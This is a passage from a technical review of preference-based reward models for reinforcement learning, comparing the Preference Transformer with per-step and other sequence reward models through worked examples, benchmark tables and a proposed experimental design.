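The scores of the two clips then replace the partial returns in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the network learns the rewards and the weights together from the labels.

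Here is the calculation for an invented clip in which a robot takes two good strides and then stumbles.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, row 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attention, row 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Attention, row 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weight (column average) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Weight × reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The clip scores −0.8. With equal weights it would score 0, because the two strides would cancel out the stumble. If the other clip in the pair scores 0, the model predicts a 31% chance that the labeler will choose this one, compared with 50% under equal weights.

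Later steps can change a step's weight but not its reward. If the robot had taken a third good stride instead of stumbling, the network might have given each step a weight of 1/3. The rewards for the first two steps would still have been 1, because the mask prevents them from depending on later steps.

The model's history also starts where the clip starts. In a 100-step clip, the reward for the last step can depend on all three seconds of behaviour, but the reward for the first can depend only on that step. If a clip begins in the middle of a double backflip, the model has no direct record of any turn the robot completed earlier.

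Kim and colleagues used a small causal transformer, with one layer in most experiments and three for the backflips. Training it on 1,000 labels from the maze task took less than ten minutes on a single graphics card.

### An average, not a sum

Each row of attention sums to 1, so the weights do too, and the score is a weighted average of the rewards. Kim and colleagues describe their formula as a generalisation of the standard one, which it would match if rewards ignored history and every weight were 1. Their network can't produce those weights for a clip of more than one step. It comes closest when it gives each of the $H$ steps a weight of $1/H$, which makes the score the mean reward.

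For clips of equal length, averaging the rewards instead of summing them changes only the scale. In a 100-step clip, multiplying every reward by 100 and taking an equally weighted average gives the same score as summing the original rewards. Kim and colleagues used 100-step clips throughout, so averaging didn't affect what their model could represent.

The choice between summing and averaging rewards matters when clips differ in length. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its dock, and one clip shows it arriving after three steps and another after six. The sums are −3 and −6, so the standard model gives the three-step clip a 95% chance of being chosen. Both averages are −1, whatever the weights, so the averaging model gives it 50%. Averaging would therefore remove the information that made pairs of unequal length useful in the delivery game.

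The Preference Transformer could still fit such labels by making the reward depend on the step number. With rewards of −1, −3, −5 and so on, the average over $n$ steps is $-n$, as the labels require. However, the sixth step would then have a reward of −11 instead of −1, so the model would predict the choices correctly from badly distorted step rewards.

Averaging reward over a clip may match some human judgements better than summing it. In the cold-water experiment, most students chose the trial with more total discomfort but a lower average. If labelers neglect duration in the same way, a model that averages will predict their choices between clips of different lengths better than one that sums, but it will do worse if they care how long the robot takes.

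Unlike fixed position weights, attention can also come close to the peak-end rule. If half the rows put all their weight on the worst step and the other half put it on the last, the score is the average of the two. The network can find the worst step by its content and, if all clips have the same length, the last step by its number.

### Do the weights show what mattered?

Kim and colleagues plotted the learned rewards and weights for two clips of the four-legged ant in a large maze. In the successful clip, the reward rose as the ant approached the goal, and the weight spiked when it turned right towards it. In the other clip, the ant struggled in a corner and then flipped over. The reward stayed low, and the weight spiked at the flip. Kim and colleagues conclude that the weights capture the events critical to the human decision.

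The spikes are in sensible places, but two clips, even with further examples on video, can't establish this. The labelers only chose between the clips in each pair and didn't mark the moments that decided their choice. A stronger test would be to have people mark those moments, then compare the marks with the model's weights on clips held out of training.

Another reason for caution is that the label depends only on each weight multiplied by its reward. In the example above, the weights were 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 and the rewards 1, 1 and −2. Equal weights of a third with rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and −3.6 give the same three products and the same score. The stumble is moderately bad but important in the first version, and very bad but no more important than the strides in the second. Labels for this clip cannot distinguish the two versions. The difference matters because policy training uses the rewards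 and discards the weights.

In principle, a model with history-dependent rewards doesn't need weights, because its step rewards can add up to any clip score. Weights can still make some patterns easier to learn from a few hundred labels.

*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model that has no separate weights for the steps. It processes the states and the actions in two separate causal transformers of three layers each. Cross-attention then relates the two, so the representation of each state draws on the actions up to that point, and vice versa. The network combines the results into one reward per step and adds up the rewards. The last operation is a plain sum, so an important step has to stand out through the size of its reward, though Zhao and colleagues say that this isn't a simple equal sum because attention inside the network influences every reward. Because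 the model adds the rewards instead of averaging them, a longer clip can accumulate a larger penalty.

PrefMMT motivates its design with judgements that depend on a state and an action together. When a robot picks something up, for example, people may prefer a smooth, arcing motion if the object is fragile but accept a direct path if it is sturdy. The Preference Transformer can also represent such judgements, because states and actions have separate embeddings in the same sequence and attention can relate them. PrefMMT builds the separation between states and actions into the network instead of leaving it to be learned.

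*PrefMoE* (2026) adds a mixture of experts to a similar network. Several subnetworks combine state and action information, and a router sets how much each one contributes. This design is meant to handle labels from people or programs that use different criteria, which a single reward model would blend together.

### Importance from prediction

All these models learn how to divide credit among the steps from the labels alone. Labels are scarce, so other researchers add a second source of information.

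Verma and Metcalf use a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the environment. Their model is a transformer that predicts the next state from the states and actions in a clip. They assume that the steps it relies on most are also the ones a person relies on to judge the clip. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the model gave high attention to the moments when the player lined up to leap from a platform.

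Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, averages the world model's attention to each step over its layers to get an importance $\alpha_t$. It then multiplies this by the clip's predicted total $\hat G$ to get a target for the step's reward. The reward model minimises

$$L_{\text{labels}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. If the model currently predicts rewards of 2, 0 and 1 and the importances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the total is 3 and the targets are 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8. Training then pulls the reward away from the first step and towards the third.

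In Verma and Metcalf's equations for Hindsight PRIOR, a clip's score is an unweighted sum, and the importances appear only in an extra term. The reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, so the method helps with credit assignment but can't represent a preference about order. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the method as the Preference Transformer's formula with different weights, which doesn't match these equations.

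Importances are never negative, so all the targets in a clip have the same sign as its total reward. For two good strides and a stumble, with rewards of 1, 1 and −2, the total is 0 and so is every target. The extra term therefore penalises giving a clip both positive and negative rewards, and the labels have to counteract this when a clip mixes good and bad steps. Verma and Metcalf's agent learned nothing when they made $\lambda$ very large, possibly because a reward of 0 everywhere satisfies the extra term perfectly.

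Verma and Metcalf also tried a version that gives every step the same importance. It did about as well as the algorithm they had started from, which has no extra term, while the version using the world model's importances did better. So it seems to matter which steps get the attention, although making the attention more concentrated brought no further gain. But scripted teachers supplied the labels, so these results can't show that the world model attends to the same steps as people do. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that they are assuming this, and that people may differ in what they find important. For example, a scratch on a table may matter a great deal to the table's owner but be useless for predicting where the robot will move next.

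### Importance from experts, progress and judges

Expert demonstrations can also inform the weights. Gao and colleagues, who had found almost flat step rewards in the box-closing task, propose SPW, which gives more weight to steps that align with expert behaviour. It multiplies each step's reward by its weight before summing over the clip. Unlike the Preference Transformer, SPW doesn't learn the weights from the labels, so training can't freely offset a larger weight with a smaller reward. Its success depends on what the demonstrations cover. If the experts never drop the cup, a step in which the robot drops it may get little weight, even though the drop decided the label.

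Some training data has information about individual steps. *Robometer* (2026) trains a robot reward model on comparisons of trajectories and on targets for how much of the task is complete at each moment. The progress targets address credit assignment directly, and the comparisons help the model rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts.

A labeler could also identify which steps led to the verdict. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training language agents on long tasks, uses a judge that checks a trajectory against several criteria and cites the steps behind each decision. Each cited step gets a quality score $Q$, and uncited steps get the average score of the cited steps. A step's weight is $Q$ if the trajectory did well overall and $1-Q$ if it did badly, so good steps get more of the credit for a success and bad steps get more of the blame for a failure.

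For example, suppose two cited steps score 0.9 and 0.3, and a third step gets 0.6 because it is uncited. If credit is proportional to weight, the three steps get 50%, 17% and 33% of the credit after a success, and 8%, 58% and 33% of the blame after a failure. The total credit or blame stays the same, and no step gets blame in a successful trajectory. DRACO uses these weights to train the agent directly instead of fitting a reward model. People who compare clips could supply similar information by clicking on the moment that decided their choice, though each label would take some extra time.

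### Looking ahead instead of back

The rewards in the Preference Transformer depend on the past. By contrast, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) make the reward for a step depend on what happens in the next $k$ steps of the clip in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, because a bad gamble can still succeed by luck.

In their example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that wins 10% of the time and otherwise loses. The labeled data contains four pairs. A win beats the safe option in two of them, a win beats a loss in the third, and the safe option beats a loss in the fourth. Three of the five gambles in these pairs are wins, far more than the true rate of 10%.

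Suppose a per-step model starts with every reward at 0 and takes one training step of size 1 on these labels. The reward for choosing the gamble rises to 0.5, and the reward for choosing the safe option falls to −0.5. The rewards for the outcome states become 1.5 for a win, −1 for a loss and −0.5 for the safe outcome. At the true odds, the gamble is worth 0.5 + 0.15 − 0.9 = −0.25 and the safe option is worth −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore gamble.

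Hindsight preference learning would instead learn two rewards for the gamble, perhaps 1 when a win follows and −1 when a loss follows, and then average them over the likely futures from that state and action. At the true 10% chance of winning, the average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the method correctly rates the gamble as a bad choice.

To do this for a robot, the method uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, to summarise the next $k$ steps as a short list of numbers. Its encoder is a transformer with the attention mask reversed, so each step draws only on itself and later steps. A second network learns which summaries are likely after each state and action. Both networks train on a large set of unlabeled trajectories, which should reflect how likely different futures are better than a few labeled pairs would. The method computes the final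 reward by averaging over several summaries that the second network generates.

The labels in the gambling example come from an ordinary per-step reward, so the example shows poor credit assignment from an unrepresentative sample. It is not evidence about whether people judge clips as a whole. Averaging over futures also removes any preference about order. For example, the guide robot should point the same way twice, either left or right. The model can learn that pointing left is good if another left follows and bad if a right follows. But if both futures are equally common in the data, pointing left and pointing right end up with the same reward, which gives the robot no incentive to be consistent.

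*PAWS* (2026) does not divide a clip's label among its steps. It argues that a model trained on whole clips becomes unreliable when a learner uses it to score single steps, whose values the labels don't determine. PAWS therefore learns an advantage for a whole segment of behaviour and applies it to the whole segment when updating the policy. This removes the mismatch between training and use, but a segment's advantage still doesn't identify which step was the mistake.

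## Do sequence reward models learn better rewards than per-step models?

Kim and colleagues compared the Preference Transformer with a per-step network and an LSTM based on Early and colleagues' design, training all three reward models on the same human labels. They used twelve public datasets of recorded robot behaviour. Four show the ant in a maze, four show the hopper or the walker moving forward, and four show a robot arm that a person steers to lift a cube or put a can in a bin.

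For each dataset, the researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of 100-step clips. Each reward model then assigned a reward to every recorded step. The researchers trained a policy on those rewards with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an algorithm that learns only from recordings. A score of 0 means the policy does as well as random movement, and 100 means it does as well as an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

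The table shows averages over four datasets, with eight runs on each. The last column is for policies trained on the task's own reward.

| Robot | Labels | Per-step | LSTM | Transformer | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Ant in a maze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and walker | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Hopper and walker | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
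| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

With human labels, the transformer had the best average for every type of robot. Chance differences between runs can't explain its lead in the mazes. In one medium-sized maze, it scored 70 with a standard deviation of 4, while the per-step model scored 31 with a standard deviation of 17. For the robot arm, its 2-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation of every score used to calculate it. All eight runs used the same labels, so the standard deviations don't show how much the scores would change with a new set of queries.

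For the hopper and walker, one dataset accounts for 18 of the transformer's 21-point lead. On recordings made while a hopper was still learning, the transformer averaged 84.5, and the per-step model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3. One run scoring about 90 and seven scoring about 0 would give almost exactly these per-step figures. The per-step reward therefore probably worked as well as the transformer's in one run and failed completely in the rest, so its average mainly reflects how often training failed.

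These labels are also somewhat doubtful. Kim and colleagues report that most of the datasets, including this one with its 500 queries, took at most ten minutes each to label. That is at most 1.2 seconds per answer, although each clip lasts three seconds. Unless the figure is a mistake, the labelers often answered before the clips had finished, so they had little chance to judge a whole sequence.

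### The same test with scripted labels

Scripted labels have exactly the form that a per-step model assumes. If the transformer did better only because people's judgements depend on history, its advantage should disappear when a script supplies the labels.

In the mazes it hardly shrank. The transformer led the per-step model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 with scripted ones. The extra 5 points aren't consistent either, because human labels increased the lead on two of the four datasets and reduced it on the other two. Most of the advantage in the mazes therefore needs an explanation that has nothing to do with human judgement. (The LSTM and the transformer have identical scores and standard deviations on one maze with scripted labels, which may be a copying error.)

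On the hopper and walker tasks, the transformer's lead grew from less than 1 point with scripted labels to 21 with human ones, but all of this growth came from the hopper. These results look more favourable to the theory, though much of the difference could be due to noise. On one of the two hopper datasets, which mixes expert and mediocre behaviour, the transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human labels. It is not obvious why scripted labels should be so much worse for the transformer, since the script never makes a mistake. The standard deviations on that dataset were around 30, so a few failed runs could have produced much of the difference.

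A sequence model could reliably outperform a per-step model with human labels just because it is less affected by wrong labels, even if nobody judged by history. Human labels sometimes contradict each other, unlike those from a noiseless script.

### What else could help a transformer?

Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer did well with scripted labels because it used history to produce a better-shaped reward, which guides the policy more clearly towards its goal. The ant's task reward is zero except near the goal. A reward that depends on the last 100 steps can encourage progress anywhere in the maze by comparing the ant's current and earlier positions. This would help the policy whether or not the labeler cared about history. But a per-step reward that rises steadily towards the goal would give similar guidance, so the benefit of shaping doesn't prove that the reward must depend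 on history.

The two models were also trained differently. Kim and colleagues list dropout and weight decay among the transformer's settings, but not among the per-step model's. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay pulls the network's weights towards zero. Both discourage a network from memorising a few hundred labels.

The models also combine rewards differently. The per-step model sums them, while the transformer takes a weighted average. Raising every reward in a 100-step clip by 0.05 therefore adds 5 to the per-step model's score, enough to change a predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.993. The same change adds only 0.05 to the transformer's score, which gives a probability of 0.51. The per-step model can therefore fit its labels with far smaller changes in reward, and may reach the flat part of the logistic curve before it has learned much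 about which steps matter.

The reward models also differ in size. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) lists parameter counts for several complete systems, including one that uses the same policy-learning networks but no reward model. Subtracting that system's count from the others leaves about 70,000 parameters for the per-step reward network, 230,000 for the LSTM and 2.7 million for the transformer.

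Like the transformer, the LSTM can remember earlier steps, but with human labels it beat the per-step model by only 4 points in the mazes and did worse than it on the robot arm. Access to earlier steps alone therefore can't explain the transformer's 25-point lead over the LSTM in the mazes. That lead could come from retrieving those steps more accurately, from the importance weights, or from easier training.

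### A retuned per-step model

Hejna and Sadigh also tested the weak-baseline explanation. They trained their own per-step reward model on Kim and colleagues' human labels for the hopper, walker and robot arm. Like the original, it had two layers of 256 units, but they tuned it carefully and trained it on random excerpts of the labelled clips, usually 64 steps out of 100. They argue that this kind of data augmentation doesn't suit history-dependent models. The policies were again trained with IQL.

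| Dataset | Original per-step model | Retuned per-step model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, recordings from training | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 |
| Hopper, expert and mediocre | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 |
| Walker, recordings from training | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Walker, expert and mediocre | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 |
| Lifting a cube, skilled operator | 84.8 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Lifting a cube, several operators | 91.0 | 90.0 | 86.8 |
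| Moving a can, skilled operator | 68.0 | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| Moving a can, several operators | 47.5 | 53.6 | 50.5 |

The retuned model beat the transformer's published score on five of the eight datasets. It averaged 87.8 on the hopper and walker and 79.7 on the robot arm, compared with the transformer's 83.7 and 74.7. On the first hopper dataset, it scored 70.2 with a standard deviation of 35 over five runs, about what four runs near 88 and one failure would produce. Tuning seems to have made failures much rarer, and the successful runs were probably about as good as the transformer's.

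This comparison is biased towards the per-step model, because Hejna and Sadigh tuned that model but copied the transformer's scores from the earlier paper. Kim and colleagues say that more attention layers and longer training can improve their transformer, so retuning might have raised its scores too. The experiment does show that the original gap on these eight datasets was not evidence of a limit on what per-step rewards can express. Hejna and Sadigh didn't test the mazes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same is true there.

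They also showed that a per-step reward model can be sensitive to the number of training steps. On a simulated drawer-opening task, the model underfitted with too few steps and overfitted with too many, and both led to worse policies. Choosing the right number usually requires a separate set of validation labels, which are hard to spare when there are only 100 labels in total.

### Crowd labels and three ways to train a policy

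Yuan and colleagues report the missing maze results. Their per-step model was stronger than Kim and colleagues' in several respects. It averaged three networks, each with three layers, and kept every reward between −1 and 1. They compared it with their own version of the Preference Transformer, using labels from crowd workers and from a script, with three runs per setting.

They also trained policies with three algorithms that learn from recordings: IQL, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and TD3+BC, which adds imitation of the recorded actions to a standard reinforcement learning method. Each cell in the table gives the per-step model's average score, then the transformer's. The robot hand has to twirl a pen, open a door or hammer a nail.

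| Policy algorithm | Labels | Ant in a maze | Hopper, walker and cheetah | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Crowd | 55.9 / 56.1 | 73.3 / 69.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| IQL | Scripted | 58.9 / 57.7 | 73.7 / 69.9 | 53.5 / 55.4 |
| CQL | Crowd | 37.1 / 50.1 | 50.1 / 55.7 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| CQL | Scripted | 29.3 / 45.6 | 50.9 / 52.1 | 42.4 / 41.6 |
| TD3+BC | Crowd | 23.8 / 25.4 | 51.9 / 71.8 | 1.8 / 5.6 |
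| TD3+BC | Scripted | 28.4 / 21.6 | 74.8 / 63.3 | 2.6 / 5.4 |

With IQL, the algorithm Kim and colleagues had used, the transformer's advantage in the mazes vanished. The comparison is even closer on the four mazes that both studies tested:

| Labels | Per-step, Kim and colleagues | Per-step, Yuan and colleagues | Transformer, Kim and colleagues | Transformer, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
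| Human | 20.2 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Scripted | 26.3 | 57.5 | 50.0 | 52.7 |

The transformer's scores hardly changed between the studies, while the per-step model's more than doubled. Better human labelers can't be the whole reason, because the same thing happened with scripted labels. The studies also used different queries, but better or more numerous queries might well have helped the transformer too. The simplest explanation for most of the original gap in the mazes is that the original per-step baseline was weak.

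The result also reversed on the hopper dataset that produced most of the transformer's lead in the first study. With crowd labels and IQL, the per-step model scored 87.1 on it and the transformer 22.7. This accounts for the per-step model's higher average for the running robots, since the transformer would lead by 74.9 to 71.6 without this dataset. Either kind of model can fail badly on it, so a benchmark average that includes it is weak evidence of which is generally better.

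Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable and better on average with crowd labels, particularly in tasks that rarely give rewards. They suggest that it captures key events in a way that matches human judgement. With CQL, the transformer led in the mazes by 13 points with crowd labels and by 16 with scripted labels, so human judgement isn't needed to explain this result either.

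The strongest support for their view comes from all the averages taken together. With crowd labels, the transformer scored higher in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and robot type, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. With scripted labels, it scored higher in only four. One would expect this pattern if people's labels depended on history, but also if the transformer were better at ignoring mistakes, since crowd workers make more of them than a script does.

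The eight wins also aren't independent, since the three algorithms used the same labels and some of the leads depend on a few failed runs. In the hammering task with expert recordings and crowd labels, the per-step model averaged 91 over three IQL runs, with a standard deviation of 62. Two runs at about 127 and one at about 19 would produce these figures. That task alone accounts for most of the transformer's lead on the robot hand with IQL. With TD3+BC, the per-step model's walker scores on one dataset had a standard deviation of 59.

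The IQL rows may matter most in practice, because IQL had the highest average scores with crowd labels. A designer using IQL would have gained nothing in the mazes by choosing a transformer.

### Can policy scores measure a reward?

All these comparisons judge a reward by the policy that an algorithm learns from it. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can be misleading on D4RL, the collection that includes the maze, hopper and walker datasets. Earlier work found that common algorithms could learn good policies on D4RL from rewards that were zero everywhere, random, or the negative of the true reward. These algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so they may learn a good policy just because that behaviour is competent.

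A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good reward. A low score may also be ambiguous, because a reward can rank clips correctly and still have a scale or offset that makes the algorithm learn poorly. In the results above, agents trained with the retuned per-step model outscored agents trained with the task reward on the hopper and walker, by 87.8 to 84.4, even though the task reward defines the score. Since training with the task reward doesn't guarantee the best score, coming close to its result doesn't show that a model has recovered the right reward.

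Choi and colleagues built new datasets from simulated robot tasks on which wrong rewards should lead to bad policies. Existing methods failed on many of the tasks, even with large numbers of labels. Datasets like these would allow a better comparison of sequence models with per-step ones.

Kim and colleagues also compared policies without using the task reward. They watched pairs of anonymised maze runs from policies trained on different reward models and chose the better run in each pair. They preferred the policies trained with the transformer to those trained with either of the other two models. This is useful evidence that those policies behaved better, but it doesn't show why, and the judges had designed the transformer.

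A more direct test would measure how well each reward model predicts held-out human choices. This would remove the policy algorithm from the comparison and show whether the transformer has learned something about how people judge behaviour or has only made policy training more reliable.

### Do the importance weights show what people noticed?

The weight spikes in the two clips that Kim and colleagues selected are hard to interpret, because the ant's turn and flip are also moments of unusual motion. A simple program that marked every sudden rotation of the ant's body would find many of the same moments without any labels.

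The scripted labels allow an easy check without new data from people. A script counts every step equally, so the correct weights for its labels are all the same. Researchers could train one transformer on scripted labels and another on human labels, then plot their weights for the same clips. If both transformers gave extra weight to the flip, the spike would probably come from the network's design or the motion itself. If only the transformer trained on human labels did, that would be better evidence that the flip influenced people's choices.

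Yuan and colleagues' labeling platform lets people mark important moments, which researchers could compare with a transformer's weights. In one experiment, workers marked key steps in recordings of an agent finding its way through simple mazes, and a network learned to predict them. Using the predicted steps as intermediate goals raised TD3+BC's score from 60 to 132 in a medium maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one. The marks contain useful information, but this experiment didn't compare them with the weights.

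Such a comparison would need a stronger baseline than equal weights. Suppose labelers mark one moment in each 100-step clip, and a model puts 30% of its weight within five steps of the mark. Equal weights would put at most 11% there, so the model would seem to do well. But if the program that marks sudden rotations also reached 30%, the model's weights would be no better than that program at locating the marked moments. It would also help to have two people mark each clip, because the model can't be expected to agree with one person more than people agree with each other.

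Eye tracking could show whether people look at the moments with the highest weights, but not whether those moments determine their choices. People may look at a moment because it is confusing and then decide on other grounds. Editing the clips would test the effect on choices more directly. Researchers could hide the highest-weighted moment in one copy of a clip and a random moment of equal length in another. If the weights are right, hiding the highest-weighted moment should change people's choices more often.

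An importance weight that peaks at the right moment doesn't show that the model has learned what mattered about that moment. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a labeler who always wants a robot arm to pick up a large red box instead of a small blue one, because of its size. As with the blue carpet near the dock, a reward model can fit these labels using the wrong cue, in this case color. A weight that peaked as the arm grasped the box would look sensible whether the model had learned size or color.

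To address this, they collect a short reason with each choice, such as "because it avoids collisions". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers that defines a direction. The method splits each clip's representation into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, and trains the reward model to predict the choice mainly from the first part. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy at predicting preferences when irrelevant features change, and up to twice the baselines' performance on new tasks.

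Hwang and colleagues represent each clip by combining separate representations of its steps, without a network that carries information from one step to the next. Their gains therefore come from learning more from each label, not from a better memory of the clip. Researchers could also use labelers' stated reasons to test a sequence model. If a labeler writes "because it fell over", the model's weight on each step should peak near the fall, and editing the input so that the robot is upright should raise the clip's score.

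### An experiment to separate history from capacity

A fair test would change only one thing about the network at a time. A transformer makes this possible because its attention mask determines which steps it can use. Masking earlier steps as well as later ones makes the rewards per-step without reducing the number of parameters. The experimenter would also have to remove the step number from the input so that the rewards can't depend on position.

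The comparison needs five models:

| Model | Reward can use earlier steps | Learned importance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small per-step network, well tuned | No | No |
| Masked transformer | No | No |
| Masked transformer with weights | No | Yes |
| Transformer with history | Yes | No |
| Preference Transformer | Yes | Yes |

All five models should combine rewards on the same scale, and each should get the same number of tuning attempts. If the masked transformer beats the small network, the cause is capacity or training. If the version with history then beats the masked one, and neither uses weights, the cause must be access to earlier steps. Comparing each version with and without weights would show whether unequal weighting helps on its own.

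Each model should learn from three sets of labels for the same queries. One set comes from people, and another comes from a script that makes no mistakes. The third comes from the same script with errors added about as often as people contradict themselves on repeated queries, and more often on pairs that people find hard. If using history improves the learned reward with human labels but not with the error-prone script's labels, a greater tolerance for mistakes can't explain the gain. The script's reward should also match the labelers' instructions.

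The main measure should be accuracy on new human comparisons. If two models disagree on 15% of these and the better model is right in 60% of the disagreements, its accuracy is 3 percentage points higher. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 1,300 comparisons, or roughly four hours of labeling at 12 seconds each. The test would also need several labelers and several independent sets of training queries, because one person's habits or one lucky sample could otherwise decide the result.

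Ordinary clips might still contain too few cases in which history matters, so part of the test set should consist of staged pairs that differ only in the order of their steps. Any per-step reward with equal weights gives both clips in such a pair the same total. If people agree about which order is better and the transformer with history predicts their choice, its advantage over the masked transformer without weights can't come from capacity.

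## How is a policy trained when the reward belongs to a history or a clip?

A reward model that perfectly predicts people's choices between clips can still guide a robot badly. The model is trained with labels and a loss that apply to whole clips, but most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward for each step and assume that it depends only on the current state and action.

### What the Preference Transformer passes to the policy

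Kim and colleagues compute the reward for each step of a trajectory by feeding the Preference Transformer that step and the 99 before it. They keep the network's reward for the last step in this window, then move the window forward by one step. The reward can therefore reflect the last three seconds of behaviour, but if the robot picked up a key four seconds ago, that event is no longer in the window.

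The sliding window also changes which of the network's outputs matter. A label constrains a weighted average of 100 rewards, one for each position in the clip. In policy training, every reward after the first three seconds comes from position 100. If the network usually gave that position little weight, a large error there would barely affect the loss but would distort nearly all the rewards the policy receives.

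Policy training does not use the importance weights. Suppose a robot carries a full cup for four steps. In one clip it hurries and spills the drink at the end, and in the other it walks slowly.

| | Fast clip with a spill | Slow clip |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1, 1, −2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Weights | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Weighted score | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Sum without weights | 1.0 | 0.8 |

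The model predicts a 79% chance that the labeler will choose the slow clip, because most of the weight in the fast clip falls on the spill. Without the weights, the fast clip has the higher total, so an algorithm that maximises the sum of rewards will favour hurrying and spilling. The ranking is reversed only when the weights are quite uneven, and Kim and colleagues' policies did well without using the weights, but the loss does not prevent such a reversal.

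Keeping the weights isn't straightforward either. A step's weight depends on the whole clip, including what happens later, and a step in the middle of a long episode belongs to 100 overlapping windows, so its weight may differ in each. Averaging these weights would take little extra computation, since the network computes them anyway, but the reward for a step would then depend on events up to 99 steps later. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights could help stabilise the learning of values, and leave this to future work.

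### A policy that can't remember

Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, with a key on the leftmost square and a locked door on the rightmost. It earns a reward for reaching the door with the key, and its state contains only its position. On the middle square, it has to go left before it has the key and right afterwards. If its policy always makes the same choice there, the robot either never reaches the key or never gets from the key to the door. A policy that chooses directions at random eventually succeeds, but even the best one takes about 28 moves on average. If the state also records whether the robot has the key, a policy can succeed in six moves.

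Value estimates have the same problem. The square next to the door is worth almost the full reward to a robot with the key and much less to one without it, but a network whose only input is the position has to assign the same value in both cases.

In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the policy and value networks received only the current state. The researchers also tested networks whose input included one number from the history, the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. The table shows average scores with human labels.

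| Robot | Reward model | Current state only | With previous predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Transformer | 49.4 | 37.8 |
| Ant in a maze | LSTM | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| Hopper and walker | Transformer | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| Hopper and walker | LSTM | 71.0 | 51.9 |

All four averages fell. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because IQL, the algorithm that trains the policy, assumes a Markovian task and has settings tuned for such tasks. Some of the drop may also be due to chance, since the transformer's largest fall, from 84.5 to 55.8 on one hopper dataset, came with a standard deviation of 31.

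This is weak evidence against giving policies a memory. The previous reward doesn't indicate whether the robot has a key, unless the reward happens to encode that. The scores also measure things like forward speed or reaching a goal, which a policy can achieve without memory. The double backflip would be a better test, because the right action there may depend on how many turns the robot has made.

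A designer could give the policy more memory by letting it see the last 100 states and actions, or by using a recurrent network. If the reward model is an LSTM, the policy can take the reward model's memory as an extra input. The next memory and the reward depend only on the current memory, state and action, so the learned task is Markovian when the state and memory are taken together. But the robot then has to run the reward model whenever it acts.

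### A memory written by hand

Alinejad and colleagues' method, RLAF, uses an automaton to give the policy a much smaller memory. In their Dungeon Quest task, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid needs a sword and a shield to defeat a dragon, and the sword is in a chest that it needs a key to open. The automaton's state records how far the agent has got. The learned reward depends on this state as well as the agent's position, so the same square can have one reward before the agent finds the key and another afterwards.

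The automaton also produces the labels, using a score that rewards completed subgoals and penalises distance to the next one. With 10 points per subgoal and a penalty of 0.1 per square, an agent that has the key and stops six squares from the chest scores 9.4, while one that stops next to the key without taking it scores −0.1.

From the resulting labels, RLAF fits step rewards whose discounted sum $\hat R$ gives the better trajectory a lead of at least $m$ over the worse one, using the loss

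$$\max\left(0,\; m - (\hat R_{\text{better}} - \hat R_{\text{worse}})\right)$$

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is exactly zero once the lead reaches $m$. RLAF has a static version, which learns the reward once from random behaviour, and a dynamic version, which alternates between collecting new trajectories, updating the reward and improving the policy.

Alinejad and colleagues compared both versions with several baselines, including a hand-written reward and a reward machine. On two of four grid tasks, the dynamic version eventually earned the most reward per step of training. On the other two, both versions were competitive with the baselines and often better. Both also beat every baseline on a car task with limited energy and a warehouse task with a state made up of 12 numbers.

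It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from learning through comparisons. RLAF's labels reflect the physical distance to the next subgoal, which the baselines' rewards leave out, so RLAF may have done better because of this extra information. In the car and warehouse tasks, the state already lists which items the agent has collected or which subtasks it has completed, so success there doesn't show that the automaton's memory was necessary.

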